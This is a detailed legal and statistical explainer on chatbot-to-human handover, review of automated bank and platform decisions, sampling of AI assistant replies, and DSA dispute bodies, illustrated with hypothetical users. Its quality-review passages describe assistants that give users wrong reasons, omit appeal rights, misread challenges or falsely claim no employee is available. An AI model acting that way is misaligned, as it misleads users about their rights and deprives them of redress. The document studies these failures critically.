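In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council give chatbots and robo-advice as examples of such tools. Before the contract is concluded, human help should be free and available during business hours. Afterwards, cases that justify human help could include a contract renewal, major difficulties for the consumer, or a need for further explanation of the terms, provided that it does not place an undue burden on the trader.

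Mehret has no contract yet, so she seems to qualify. The bank can object that Article 16d is about "adequate explanations" of a proposed contract, so an employee only has to explain the account to her. It can also object that after a refusal there is no proposed contract to explain. She can answer that paragraph 3 grants human intervention without limiting its purpose. The recitals fit the bank's reading better, since they connect the right to understanding the contract. The directive would probably let her speak to an employee instead of the chatbot, but she would still need Article 22 GDPR to make the employee reconsider the refusal.

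The right has other limits. Where another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on explanations, only those rules apply. The recitals give the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples, but not those on payment accounts. Only consumers have the right, so Tomasz could not use it for a business account. Mehret also has to rely on the Dutch rules that implement the directive. Ireland's version includes a right to speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot, according to *New Rights for Financial Services Consumers Introduced* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

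### Spain's customer service law

Spain has much more detailed rules on how a customer gets from a bot to a person. *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025) covers suppliers of basic services such as energy, passenger transport and post. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers in Spain if, in the previous year, they had at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million.

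Under Article 8, a bot must let the customer ask for a person at any point in the conversation. That person must reply in real time and identify themselves, and the company must answer 95% of such requests in under three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department, who must take over during the same conversation or, if a transfer within three minutes is impossible, contact the customer the same working day. The company may not disconnect customers because of a long wait. Its final reply must address every point the customer raised, and it may not give generic answers.

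The law entered into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, as the law firm Monlex (2026) notes. The binding transitional provision gives them twelve months, although the preamble mentions six.

Banks follow separate rules that the same law amended. They too may not use bots as the only channel and must guarantee a human operator, but they only have to answer telephone calls as soon as their resources allow. However, their service must take account of a customer's age, disability, digital skills and situation as a foreigner. This would have suited Mehret if she had moved to Valencia.

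A free social network could argue that the law does not cover it. One provision limits the law to goods and services that consumers obtain in return for something, but the definition of a customer includes people with free contracts. Tomasz would have a further problem, even in Spain, because he uses his account as a trader.

### Proposals for a general right

Outside these sectors, and outside Spain, a customer stuck with a chatbot often has no specific right to speak to a person. The European Commission's review of consumer law identified this gap, according to Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions*. *Who's the fairest of them all*, from the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that a Commission official listed a right to contact a human among the priorities for a planned Digital Fairness Act, under digital contracts.

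The European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* on 11 November 2026. The introduction lists new rules on dark patterns, influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, addictive design, prices and "fairness in contracts". A right to human contact would most likely fall under fairness in contracts, but the list does not mention one.

Article 10(1) of the proposal could also help indirectly. It would prohibit all traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. A shop whose assistant falsely told customers that no employee was available would probably break that rule. But the Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the act would not apply until 12 months after it enters into force.

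### When the assistant should hand over

A company can list the situations in which its assistant must pass a case to a person. The law requires this in some situations, and in the others it is good practice.

| Trigger | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a person | "Can I speak to someone?" | Law for online intermediaries, for consumers arranging a financial service at a distance, and for companies under the Spanish law |
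| The user contests a decision | Mehret writes that her passport is genuine | Law where Article 22(3) GDPR applies, and for DSA complaints on the stricter reading of Article 20(6) |
| The assistant has low confidence | It cannot tell a camera problem from a refusal | Good practice |
| The user may be vulnerable | Someone mentions a disability or an asylum claim | Mostly good practice; Spanish law requires some individual help |
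| The user is losing income | Tomasz cannot reach his buyers | Good practice |
| There is a legal or safety issue | A user requests their data, or reports a threat | Good practice, but legal deadlines run in any case |

Low confidence is the least reliable of these triggers for handing a case to a person, because an assistant can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. A simple rule, such as handing over after two answers that have not solved the problem, can catch some of the cases that this trigger misses.

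The bank can also look beyond the wording of the message, since few people write "I hereby contest your decision". It knows from its records that it refused Mehret an hour ago, so it could treat anything she sends in the following weeks as a possible challenge until an employee has checked.

### From the handover to a decision

The employee needs a file containing the original decision and its reasons, the software's results, the user's documents and the date of the first message. The file should include the user's own words as well as any summary by the assistant, since a summary such as "customer reports photo trouble" would hide Mehret's challenge from the employee too. No EU law prescribes such a file, but a reviewer can hardly consider all the relevant data without one. Spanish law requires a reference number so that customers can follow their case. A bank should keep any suspicion report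 out of the file that its chat staff see, because an employee who knows about the report could accidentally tip off the customer.

The AI system should pass the case to someone who can change the decision. Article 22(3) GDPR requires this where it applies. Staff at a general help desk may be unable to help, as the founder of PRAZZLE Arts found.

The deadline is one month under the GDPR and generally 15 working days under the Spanish law, while the DSA requires only timely handling. A shorter limit would be good practice when someone is losing income, for instance one working day for a first look by a person. The company should count from the user's first message, because counting only from the handover would give it extra days when the assistant is slow.

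**Interim measures.** Under Spanish law, if a customer complains about the reason for a threatened suspension of a continuing service, the company generally may not suspend the service until it has sent a reasoned reply, unless safety is at risk. This would not help someone in Tomasz's position, because the platform closed his account before he could complain. The DSA has no equivalent rule, but restoring access during a review is good practice. A platform might reasonably fear that a real thief would use the time to sell four stolen bicycles. It could keep the four listings hidden but let Tomasz read his messages and answer buyers, which would prevent much of the harm at little risk.

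**Referral to a specialist.** Some cases need a document examiner, a Polish speaker or a lawyer. Apart from the right to a supervisor under Spanish law, referral is mostly up to the company. The employee who first handled the case should remain responsible for it and tell the user who has it. The referral should not restart the deadline.

### The challenges an assistant misses

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 messages a day, 400 of which contest a decision. If it recognises 90% of these challenges, it passes 360 to a person and misses 40. Over a year, 14,600 challenges would get an automated answer and no human review, even though the company could accurately report a 90% recognition rate.

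The company could make the assistant more sensitive. Suppose it now wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,600 messages, or 192 a day. A more sensitive setting might recognise 95% of the challenges but wrongly flag 6% of the other messages, or 576 a day. Staff would then sort through 384 more ordinary messages a day to find 20 more people. At a minute each, the extra messages would take about six and a half hours, and the assistant would still miss 20 challenges.

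The 40 people are also unlikely to be a random sample. An assistant will more easily recognise a challenge from someone who writes fluently and uses words like "appeal" than from Mehret, who writes in a language she is still learning and asks why the app does not work. If she tries again in similar words, she may well fail again.

If users have a visible way to escalate a case themselves, they don't have to depend on the assistant's interpretation. The bank could put a "contest this decision" button in the refusal message, and the platform could put one on the page where Tomasz's login fails. If 30 of the 40 used it, only 10 challenges a day would still be missed. The company could find some of those by sampling the assistant's replies.

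### Queues and repeated complaints

The visible route costs money, mainly because people who aren't contesting a decision will also use it. Reviewing all 400 challenges at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours a day, and the 40 that the assistant missed account for less than seven of those. But if 5% of the people with ordinary questions also press the button, their 480 conversations at three minutes each will add 24 hours. A company can reduce this by offering one button for contesting a decision and another for talking to a general agent.

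Even a small shortage of staff produces long waits. If reviewers can finish 380 cases a day and 400 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a day and reaches 2,000 cases after 100 days, or more than five days' work. The company might then first review the cases of users who are losing income. Some people would soon learn to claim this falsely, though they would gain only an earlier review.

Repeated complaints also take up time. Under Article 12(5) GDPR, a company may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a reasonable fee for them, but it must prove that they are. Spanish banks may reject a complaint that repeats one they have already resolved for the same customer on the same facts, after giving reasons and allowing ten days for a response. However, a company should be slow to call someone repetitive if an AI assistant misread their earlier messages, since they may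 be writing again because nobody has answered them.

Fraudsters have a reason to keep trying, since the next reviewer may be more lenient. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of accepting a certain forged passport, a fraudster who reaches ten of them has about a 40% chance of getting through. The company can link all attempts to one file and allow a further review only when the user brings new evidence or points to a specific mistake. Tomasz could then return with a clearer photograph of a frame number, but a forger would gain little by sending the same document again.

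Before a platform suspends the processing of complaints from someone who keeps submitting manifestly unfounded ones, Article 23 DSA requires it to assess the case individually. It must consider the number of unfounded complaints, their share of everything the person has submitted, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intent. The platform must also explain its misuse policy in its terms, with examples and the length of the suspension. Article 23 does not mention the Article 12 contact point, so someone whose complaints are suspended should still be able to write to a person and ask why.

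## Regular quality review of automated decisions and AI responses

An employee can compare Mehret's face with her passport and open the account, but the software that rejected her keeps the same settings and may wrongly reject the next newcomer from Asmara. Quality review can find such errors even when nobody contests them.

A company that uses AI both to decide cases and to answer users has to check the decisions, such as whether the platform was right to close Tomasz's account, and also the messages in which an AI system explains a decision or answers a complaint about it. Either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a bank may rightly refuse a forged passport while its assistant wrongly tells the applicant that the photograph was blurred. A platform may also explain accurately why it closed an account that it should have left open.

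### What counts as an error in an AI reply

Customer service teams often measure how quickly an assistant answers and how users rate it. Neither measure reveals much about accuracy, since a user who believes a wrong answer may give it five stars. A reviewer can look for these errors instead:

| Error | Example | Right at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The assistant tells Tomasz that the platform removed one listing, when it closed his whole account | A correct statement of the restriction (Article 17 DSA); accurate personal data (Article 5 GDPR) |
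| Wrong reason | It blames Mehret's lighting, when the software could not recognise her type of passport | An explanation she can use to contest the refusal |
| Missed right of appeal | It confirms the closure without mentioning the complaint form or the out-of-court body | Information about redress (Articles 17 and 20 DSA) |
| Missed escalation | It treats "My passport is real" as a question about photography | Human intervention (Article 22(3) GDPR, where it applies) |

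The reviewer needs to see the decision record alongside the conversation. The advice about lighting may seem sound in the conversation alone, but the reviewer has to check it against the software's reason for refusing Mehret. A second AI system could do the simple check of screening every reply for a missing complaint link, but people should still read a random sample to find errors that both systems miss.

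None of the laws covered here expressly requires a company to sample its assistant's replies. The duty follows indirectly from the rights in the table, because a company can hardly ensure that users learn of their right to complain if it never reads those replies.

### Accuracy and accountability under the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A false entry such as "suspected identity fraud" breaches this rule.

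A wrongful refusal does not always involve inaccurate data, though. Mehret's bank may hold a true copy of her passport, a genuine selfie and the similarity score the software calculated. The bank could say that all three are accurate and that its only mistake was refusing her because of them.

The duty to check decisions therefore comes more from the GDPR's accountability requirements. Under Article 5(2), a company must be able to show that it follows the GDPR's principles, including fairness, and Article 24 requires it to review and update its compliance measures where necessary. A bank that has never measured how often it refuses genuine applicants would struggle to show that it treats them fairly. But neither article mentions sampling or sets a frequency for reviews.

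Recital 71 is more specific, calling for suitable mathematical or statistical procedures in profiling, and for measures that correct the causes of inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 build on this by advising companies to check their systems at the design stage and regularly during use, and to feed the results back into the design. They also suggest that a company using someone else's algorithm get a contractual assurance that the supplier has tested and audited it. This is useful advice for Mehret's bank, which bought its face comparison from a vendor, but neither recitals nor guidelines create binding duties.

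PANELFIT's *Introducing safeguards and minimizing risks*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, goes further on records. It says companies must record every decision an AI tool makes, whether the person asked for human intervention or contested the decision, and whether the company then changed it. Without such records, a company could not calculate its reversal rate. The GDPR's articles don't spell out this record-keeping duty, so it too is an inference from accountability.

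The EDPB considers a data protection impact assessment likely to be mandatory for very large platforms that identify systemic risks in their services. A platform could use that assessment to set out how it will test its moderation tools and which error rates it would treat as a problem.

### Accuracy reports and audits under the DSA

Article 15(1)(e) of the DSA, as Hannes Snellman reproduces it, requires a provider's transparency report to include accuracy indicators and the possible error rate for the precise purposes of its automated tools. The report must also list any safeguards. The purposes matter because a spam filter may be nearly perfect while a stolen-goods classifier is poor, and a single average for both would mostly reflect the spam filter.

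Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language, so Tomasz could compare the Polish figure with the German one. Since early 2026, the reports have had to follow common templates that the Commission adopted in November 2024.

The reporting duty covers automated tools used "for the purpose of content moderation". A system that decides complaints about removed posts fits that description fairly well. An assistant that only explains an account closure probably does not, so a platform could leave the assistant's mistakes out of its report.

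Article 15 does not define accuracy or set a minimum. A platform whose classifier was wrong in a fifth of cases could comply by reporting that error rate honestly, though it might breach its duty to enforce its terms diligently.

Some published figures show how many decisions were made but not whether they were correct. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number of profile, page and account restrictions by region and country, with reasons. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta replied that its EU reports now include account restrictions and the reasons for them across member states, and that it considered the recommendation complete. A trader can learn from these figures how common closures are in Poland, but not how many were mistakes.

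Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor examines whether the platform has met its duties under Chapter III, including those on complaints and transparency reports. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and in the last two cases the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform then has one month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so and describe what it will do instead.

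An auditor can test whether a platform calculated its error rate as it says it did. A positive opinion does not mean the rate is low, because the DSA sets no standard for it. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors. To protect the auditors' independence, Article 37 bans fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same platform.

### The EBA guidelines on remote identity checks

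Banks have no comparable duty to publish accuracy figures, but they have more detailed instructions on testing. The EBA's *Final report and guidelines on the use of remote customer onboarding solutions* (2022) has applied since October 2023 to banks and other financial institutions that accept customers remotely. Under the guidelines, a bank should state which steps of its process are fully automated and which need a person.

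Before launch, the bank should test the whole process on the kinds of customers it intends to accept this way. If its policy allows foreign residents to apply through the app, the test should include foreign passports. Testing only Dutch documents would show little about how the software treats Mehret. The bank can skip the pre-launch test if it uses electronic identification that meets EU standards.

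After launch, the bank should monitor the system continuously, even if it is fully automated, and set the scope and frequency of regular reviews. A fault in the system or an apparent rise in fraud attempts should trigger an extra review. The bank must be able to show its supervisor what it reviewed and what it corrected.

The EBA asks banks to consider one or more of the following methods: quality assurance testing, automatic alerts, automated quality reports, sample testing and manual reviews. A bank could therefore comply without sampling. One respondent objected in *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines* that the draft named sample testing without specifying what the EBA expected. The final text still gives no sample size or sampling method.

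The guidelines leave a bigger gap for Mehret because they concentrate on people whom the bank should not have accepted. If the bank finds an error that affects the system's effectiveness, it should review all affected business relationships to see whether it checked those customers sufficiently. It may then restrict or end a relationship, or report the customer. Mehret has no business relationship with the bank, so this review would not cover her.

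One paragraph does help genuine applicants. If poor evidence leaves the remote check uncertain, the bank should restart the process or redirect the person to a face-to-face check. A reviewer could check whether the bank did this in a sample of refusals. In Mehret's case, the bank restarted the process twice and never offered her a face-to-face appointment.

The guidelines were written for the old directive and, according to AMLA's *Regulatory instruments* (2025), continue to apply until AMLA's own rules on the same subject enter into force. AMLA's new standards on customer due diligence cover remote verification, so they may replace at least part of the guidelines once the Commission adopts them. The February draft, as reproduced in Springlex's *Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026), requires readable images, stored records that allow later verification, and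 proof for the supervisor that the tool meets the requirements. It has no explicit rule on sampling or on monitoring the tool after launch.

If that remains the case and the EBA guidelines lapse, supervisors would have to derive a requirement for regular testing from broader duties, such as the AMLR's requirement that human intervention ensure the accuracy of decisions about customers. AMLA plans guidelines on "ongoing monitoring", but in anti-money-laundering law that term means monitoring customers and their transactions.

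AMLA's impact assessment for the February draft was qualitative because figures were unavailable, and AMLA considered that collecting them would burden firms disproportionately. The concern about burden is more convincing for a football agent with a few clients than for a bank whose software already stores the result of every check.

| Source | What it says expressly | What a company has to infer |
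|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Keep personal data accurate; be able to demonstrate compliance | Sample decisions and measure wrongful refusals |
| DSA, Articles 15 and 42 | Publish accuracy indicators and possible error rates, by language for very large platforms | How to measure them; whether to include an assistant's replies |
| DSA, Article 37 | Undergo a yearly independent audit (very large platforms) | What level of accuracy is acceptable |
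| EBA guidelines | Test before launch and monitor continuously | Count genuine people whom the system refused |
| AMLR, Article 76(5), from July 2027 | Ensure accurate decisions through human intervention | Check regularly whether the intervention achieves this |

### How many cases to check

Suppose a platform makes a million automated decisions in six months and wants to know how many are wrong. It selects decisions at random, so that each has the same chance of selection, and has people decide them afresh. The number it needs is approximately

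n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the platform expects a 5% error rate and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point, it needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 cases. At ten minutes each, they would take about 304 hours. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 1,825 would also do for a hundred million.

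For a small language, the platform may check only 200 cases. If ten are wrong, the estimate is again 5%, but the margin is about three points either way (an exact calculation gives 2.4% to 9.0%). If the same report showed 7% for Maltese, based on 200 cases, and 5% for Polish, based on 1,825, chance alone could explain the difference. A platform that publishes error rates by language should therefore publish the sample sizes too.

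Checking 1,825 cases in each of the EU's 24 official languages would mean 43,800 cases every six months, which would take 7,300 hours at ten minutes each. All platforms together would need slightly more time than that to spend two minutes on each of a single day's complaints, so a very large platform could manage the checks.

Rare but serious decisions need their own sample. If 1% of the platform's decisions are account closures, a random sample of 1,825 will contain about 18 of them. Even if all 18 were correct, the true error rate for closures could still be as high as 15%. The platform could instead check 400 closures and 1,000 other decisions. Suppose it finds 60 errors among the closures (15%) and 40 among the others (4%). Combining the two samples would give a misleading error rate of 7.1%, because closures are 29% of the combined sample but only 1% of all decisions. Weighting each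 group's error rate by its share of all decisions gives an overall rate of 4.1%.

A bank can use the same method to compare passports from different countries or different phone models, since it already has this information. It does not normally record skin tone, and the GDPR restricts collecting data on ethnicity. To measure differences by skin tone or ethnicity, the bank could commission a test with volunteers, as the US government did.

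### Errors that appeals do not reveal

Successful appeals can miss most of a company's errors, though some companies may be tempted to use them as an error count because they require no extra data collection. Suppose users appeal against 3% of a million decisions, and the platform reverses 30% of those 30,000, the proportion the Commission reported for complaints in general. The platform has then found 9,000 errors. If 5% of the other 970,000 decisions are also wrong, another 48,500 errors remain, so the platform has found only about 16% of the total, even if it decided every appeal correctly.

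The platform could describe these results in several ways. Assume that its users published 100 million posts in the same period and that each decision concerned one post:

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 9,000 / 30,000 | 30% |
| Successful appeals as a share of decisions | 9,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| All wrong decisions as a share of decisions | 57,500 / 1,000,000 | 5.75% |
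| All wrong decisions as a share of posts | 57,500 / 100,000,000 | about 0.06% |

The highest figure is about 500 times the lowest, although the software and its mistakes are the same. A platform using the second measure could advertise 99.1% accuracy, and could raise that figure by hiding the appeal form, since fewer appeals would lead to fewer reversals. Meta's published figure of less than 0.1% has all content as its denominator, like the last row, so it is not comparable with another platform's error rate per decision.

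Platforms' accuracy figures may not be comparable even when they use the same formula. One platform may remove mostly spam, which is easy to recognise, and another mostly harassment, which depends on context. Each also judges accuracy against its own rules, usually with its own staff. A classifier that acts only on the most obvious cases will make few wrongful removals but miss many violations. A useful report would give the rate of wrongful removals, an estimate of what the software missed, and the formula for each.

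### Checking the checkers

To limit automation bias, the second reviewer should judge each case without seeing what the software or the first reviewer decided. For an AI reply, the reviewer could write down what the user needed to know before reading it.

A large sample does not help if the reviewers are unreliable. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of these and wrongly object to 2% of the correct ones. They would report an error rate of 5.9%, which is close to the true rate, but almost a third of the reported errors would be correct decisions, and the company might change software that was working in order to fix them.

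Having two people judge the same cases can expose this problem, but their raw agreement rate can be deceptive. Imagine two reviewers who examine 1,000 decisions. Each marks 50 as wrong, but they mark only 15 of the same ones. They agree on 930 cases, or 93%, mainly because both pass most decisions. If each had picked 50 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

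κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Such a low value may mean the reviewers need training or the rule is unclear. If one reviewer thinks a missing frame number suggests theft and the other does not, the platform has to settle that question before it can say whether the software was right.

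Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so the company could count one point for a wrong detail in a reply, three for a wrong reason, and ten for a missed appeal or escalation. Suppose two assistants each make 50 errors in 1,000 replies, an error rate of 5%. The first gets only small details wrong and scores 50, while the second gets 30 small details wrong, misses 20 escalations and scores 230. The weights are a judgement, and a company could choose them to make its system look better, so it should set them before the review and keep a separate count of each type of error.

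### Finding out whether refused applicants were genuine

A platform can usually look at a removed post again, but a bank often cannot tell from the file whether a refused applicant was genuine, because a selfie too dark for the software may also be too dark for an employee.

The bank could invite a random sample of refused applicants to a video call or a branch. In the earlier example, the software refused 2,930 people, of whom about 68% were genuine. If the bank invited 300 of the people refused, about 203 would be genuine. If 60% of the genuine applicants accepted but only 10% of the fraudsters did, the bank would meet about 132 people, about 92% of them genuine, and would greatly overestimate how often its refusals were wrong.

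The bank should therefore report applicants who stay away as unresolved and not assume that they are fraudsters, since many will have found another bank. Even so, if employees confirm that 122 of the 300 were genuine, at least 41% of the sampled refusals were wrong. The bank can then look for what those 122 had in common and open accounts for the ones who still want them.

### Correcting causes and reopening past cases

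A sample of 1,825 decisions with a 5% error rate contains about 91 wrong ones. Reversing only those would help 91 users but leave almost 50,000 errors among the million decisions, so the company needs to know why each error in the sample happened. If 40 of the 91 come from a rule that treats bicycles without visible frame numbers as stolen, the same rule has probably caused about 22,000 wrong decisions in total.

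The platform can then change the rule and test the new version on old cases, including real thefts, to check that it still stops thieves. If an assistant keeps omitting the complaint form, the best fix may be to add a link to the form automatically to every reply about a restriction, so that including it no longer depends on the model. Reviewing a fresh sample a few weeks later should show whether the change worked. Successful complaints and outside bodies' rulings can also point to causes, even if they come from too few users to measure how common an error is.

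Changing the rule does not help people it has already harmed, so the platform should also search its records for every closure in which the frame-number rule was decisive, have reviewers examine those cases, and restore the accounts it closed wrongly. It should contact users whom the assistant failed to tell about their right to complain, and give them more time to do so. The bank should do the same for applicants it refused because its software could not read Eritrean passports.

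The law is weaker on correcting past decisions that nobody challenged. Article 20 DSA requires a platform to reverse a decision when a complaint justifies it, but does not expressly extend the correction to users who never complained. The EBA guidelines require banks to re-examine only the customers they accepted. The clearest basis for a wider correction is Article 5(1)(d) GDPR. A company that discovers a faulty fraud rule has reason to doubt every fraud marker the rule produced, so it must take reasonable steps to correct the false ones, whether or not the people concerned have asked. This correction would clear Mehret's record, but would not by itself oblige the bank to offer her an account.

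A platform may delete the contents of a closed account once the period for complaints has ended. If reviewers find the faulty rule in the seventh month, the platform could then restore Tomasz's login but not his customer reviews. Sampling closures every month would give the platform several chances to find the error while it still has the data.

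## Review outside the company

Tomasz cannot count on the platform's quality review to find his account. If the platform rejects his complaint, he can turn to a certified dispute settlement body, a regulator or a court. Mehret can also go to a regulator or a court, but EU law provides no comparable network of certified bodies for bank customers.

### From certification to decision under Article 21 DSA

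A dispute settlement body needs a certificate from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the conditions, which include independence from platforms and users, expertise, clear public rules, and members whose pay does not depend on who wins. A certificate lasts up to five years and is valid throughout the EU, but the coordinator can revoke it. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven bodies.

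The user chooses the body, but each one covers only certain platforms, subjects and languages. Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin has a Polish form and judges whether large social media platforms followed their own rules, so it would suit Tomasz if it covers his platform. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), also in Dublin, takes account suspensions only if the platform acted because of illegal content, so it could reject his case if the platform relied on its own terms. He cannot count on trying one body after another, because a platform may refuse to engage once a body has resolved the same dispute.

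Tomasz can bring any decision that he can challenge under Article 20, and the exemption for small platforms also applies. The bodies do not all agree on whether he must complain to the platform first. The Austrian regulator RTR, which runs one of them, says users can turn to it after completing the platform's own process, while the Commission presents the two routes as alternatives. Article 21 covers disputes "including complaints that have not been resolved" internally, and the word "including" supports the Commission's view.

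The body then asks the platform for the case file. Some bodies also show the platform the user's explanation, and the platform can reverse its decision at once. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

Article 21 gives the body 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It sets no deadline for users to apply, but Appeals Centre Europe accepts appeals against account suspensions only if the suspension happened in the previous six months. Some platforms want every body to apply a six-month limit, partly because they say the GDPR requires them to delete old account data. ODS Network, the bodies' association, replies in *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) that platforms keep records of past violations for much longer. It proposes that platforms keep the file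 on a permanent suspension for at least 360 days.

Users pay the dispute settlement body nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body even if the platform wins, and it can recover its costs only from a user who "manifestly acted in bad faith". Verfassungsblog's *Moderation Made in Europe* calls this threshold almost prohibitive. If the user wins, the platform must also reimburse the user's reasonable expenses, but it is not settled whether these include a lawyer's fees.

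The decision does not bind either side. The platform only has to engage with the body in good faith, and the user can go to court at any stage.

### Decisions on the merits and by default

According to the European Commission, the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In an average half-year, users of all platforms made roughly 23,000 internal complaints for each of these disputes.

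The numbers have grown since. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285, in 65 days on average.

| Decision by Appeals Centre Europe | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform overturned after review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |
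| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users therefore won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone examined the content. The 88% mostly measures how often platforms failed to send files. Like the reversal rate for internal complaints, the 59% is not an error rate.

The results of User Rights, a body in Berlin, show a similar gap. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of proceedings concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. In cases where the platform should have supplied the content it had restricted, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and so have an interest in its success, but they also publish the less flattering 72.1% figure.

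Tomasz's prospects depend on the type of case. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services. For account suspensions, it overturned only about 35%, and it reviewed fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Since platforms control which files they send, the reviewed cases may be those where their evidence was strongest, so the 35% rate is weak evidence about the thousands of cases nobody examined.

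Platforms give several reasons for withholding files. Some say they cannot find the content. According to the AFP report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube argued in 2025 that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two later agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has started sending content.

A judge would have little reason to give weight to a default decision in Tomasz's favour, because nobody would have looked at his receipts. A reasoned decision that his listings were lawful would be much more useful in court.

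### How often platforms comply

User Rights measures compliance in two ways. The first is how often platforms handled the content in line with its conclusion, which was 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. This includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. The second is how often users got what they wanted, either through an early reversal or because the platform carried out a decision in their favour. The rates were 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

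Appeals Centre Europe has no comparable rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did in response to its decisions. It made more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them, but it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the system with its own reports of illegal content. Platforms removed only about half of it, even though HateAid also pursued internal complaints and, in many cases, out-of-court proceedings.

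Thomas Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that decisions can matter even when they are not binding, because they push platforms to reconsider and reveal recurring errors. The DSA also lists carrying out such decisions as one way very large platforms can reduce systemic risks. These benefits are clearer for the system as a whole than for a trader with a closed account. According to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Meta frequently lifted bans when the BBC asked about individual cases, which suggests that at least some were easy to correct once someone reviewed them.

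### The five problem areas in the November 2026 study

On 13 November 2026 the Commission published an external study of the system. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* summarises five areas of difficulty, and the bodies' own complaints show what each can mean for users:

- **Eligibility.** Platforms and bodies disagree about which decisions qualify. The ODS Network says that platforms have kept thousands of cases out by objecting that they acted on "behaviour". It accepts this objection for logins from blocked devices, for example, but not for repeated posts that break the rules, so a closure over listings like Tomasz's should qualify.
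- **Exchange of information.** Platforms tend to send only the disputed item, and some doubt that the GDPR lets them send more. The bodies also want the context, such as the video under which someone posted a comment. They argue that the duty of good faith provides the legal basis.
- **Signposting.** Many users never learn that the bodies exist. In one example from the ODS Network, the platform mentions them only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".
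- **Fees.** The study examines what the bodies charge in relation to disputes.
- **Implementation.** Platforms often do not carry out decisions or report what they have done.

The study concludes that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, compatible technical systems and cooperation in good faith. It recommends common practices, more transparency and specific measures for each area. It does not assess whether any platform broke the law, and does not represent the Commission's position. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Commission also asked the public for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA, which will cover out-of-court settlement.

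### The argument over fees

Sullivan and colleagues think the fee structure rewards quantity over quality. The platform pays the dispute settlement body for each case, whoever wins, so a body can increase its income by attracting more cases, and users risk nothing by bringing weak ones. Users also choose the body, so one that charges them loses cases to those that do not. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, the Italian body dropped a €10 fee, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

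In a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in 2018 and 2019, external review made providers' decisions more accurate. Complainants in the experiment paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won, and the result bound the provider. The Commission's 2020 draft of the DSA used this fee model, but the final law allows at most a nominal fee for users and makes the decisions non-binding. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the present system.

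Sullivan and colleagues draw on their work with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an initiative of technology companies that would save money if fewer users brought disputes. In a paper the partnership published in December 2025, Google, Meta, TikTok and others warned of inconsistency, abuse and escalating costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025).

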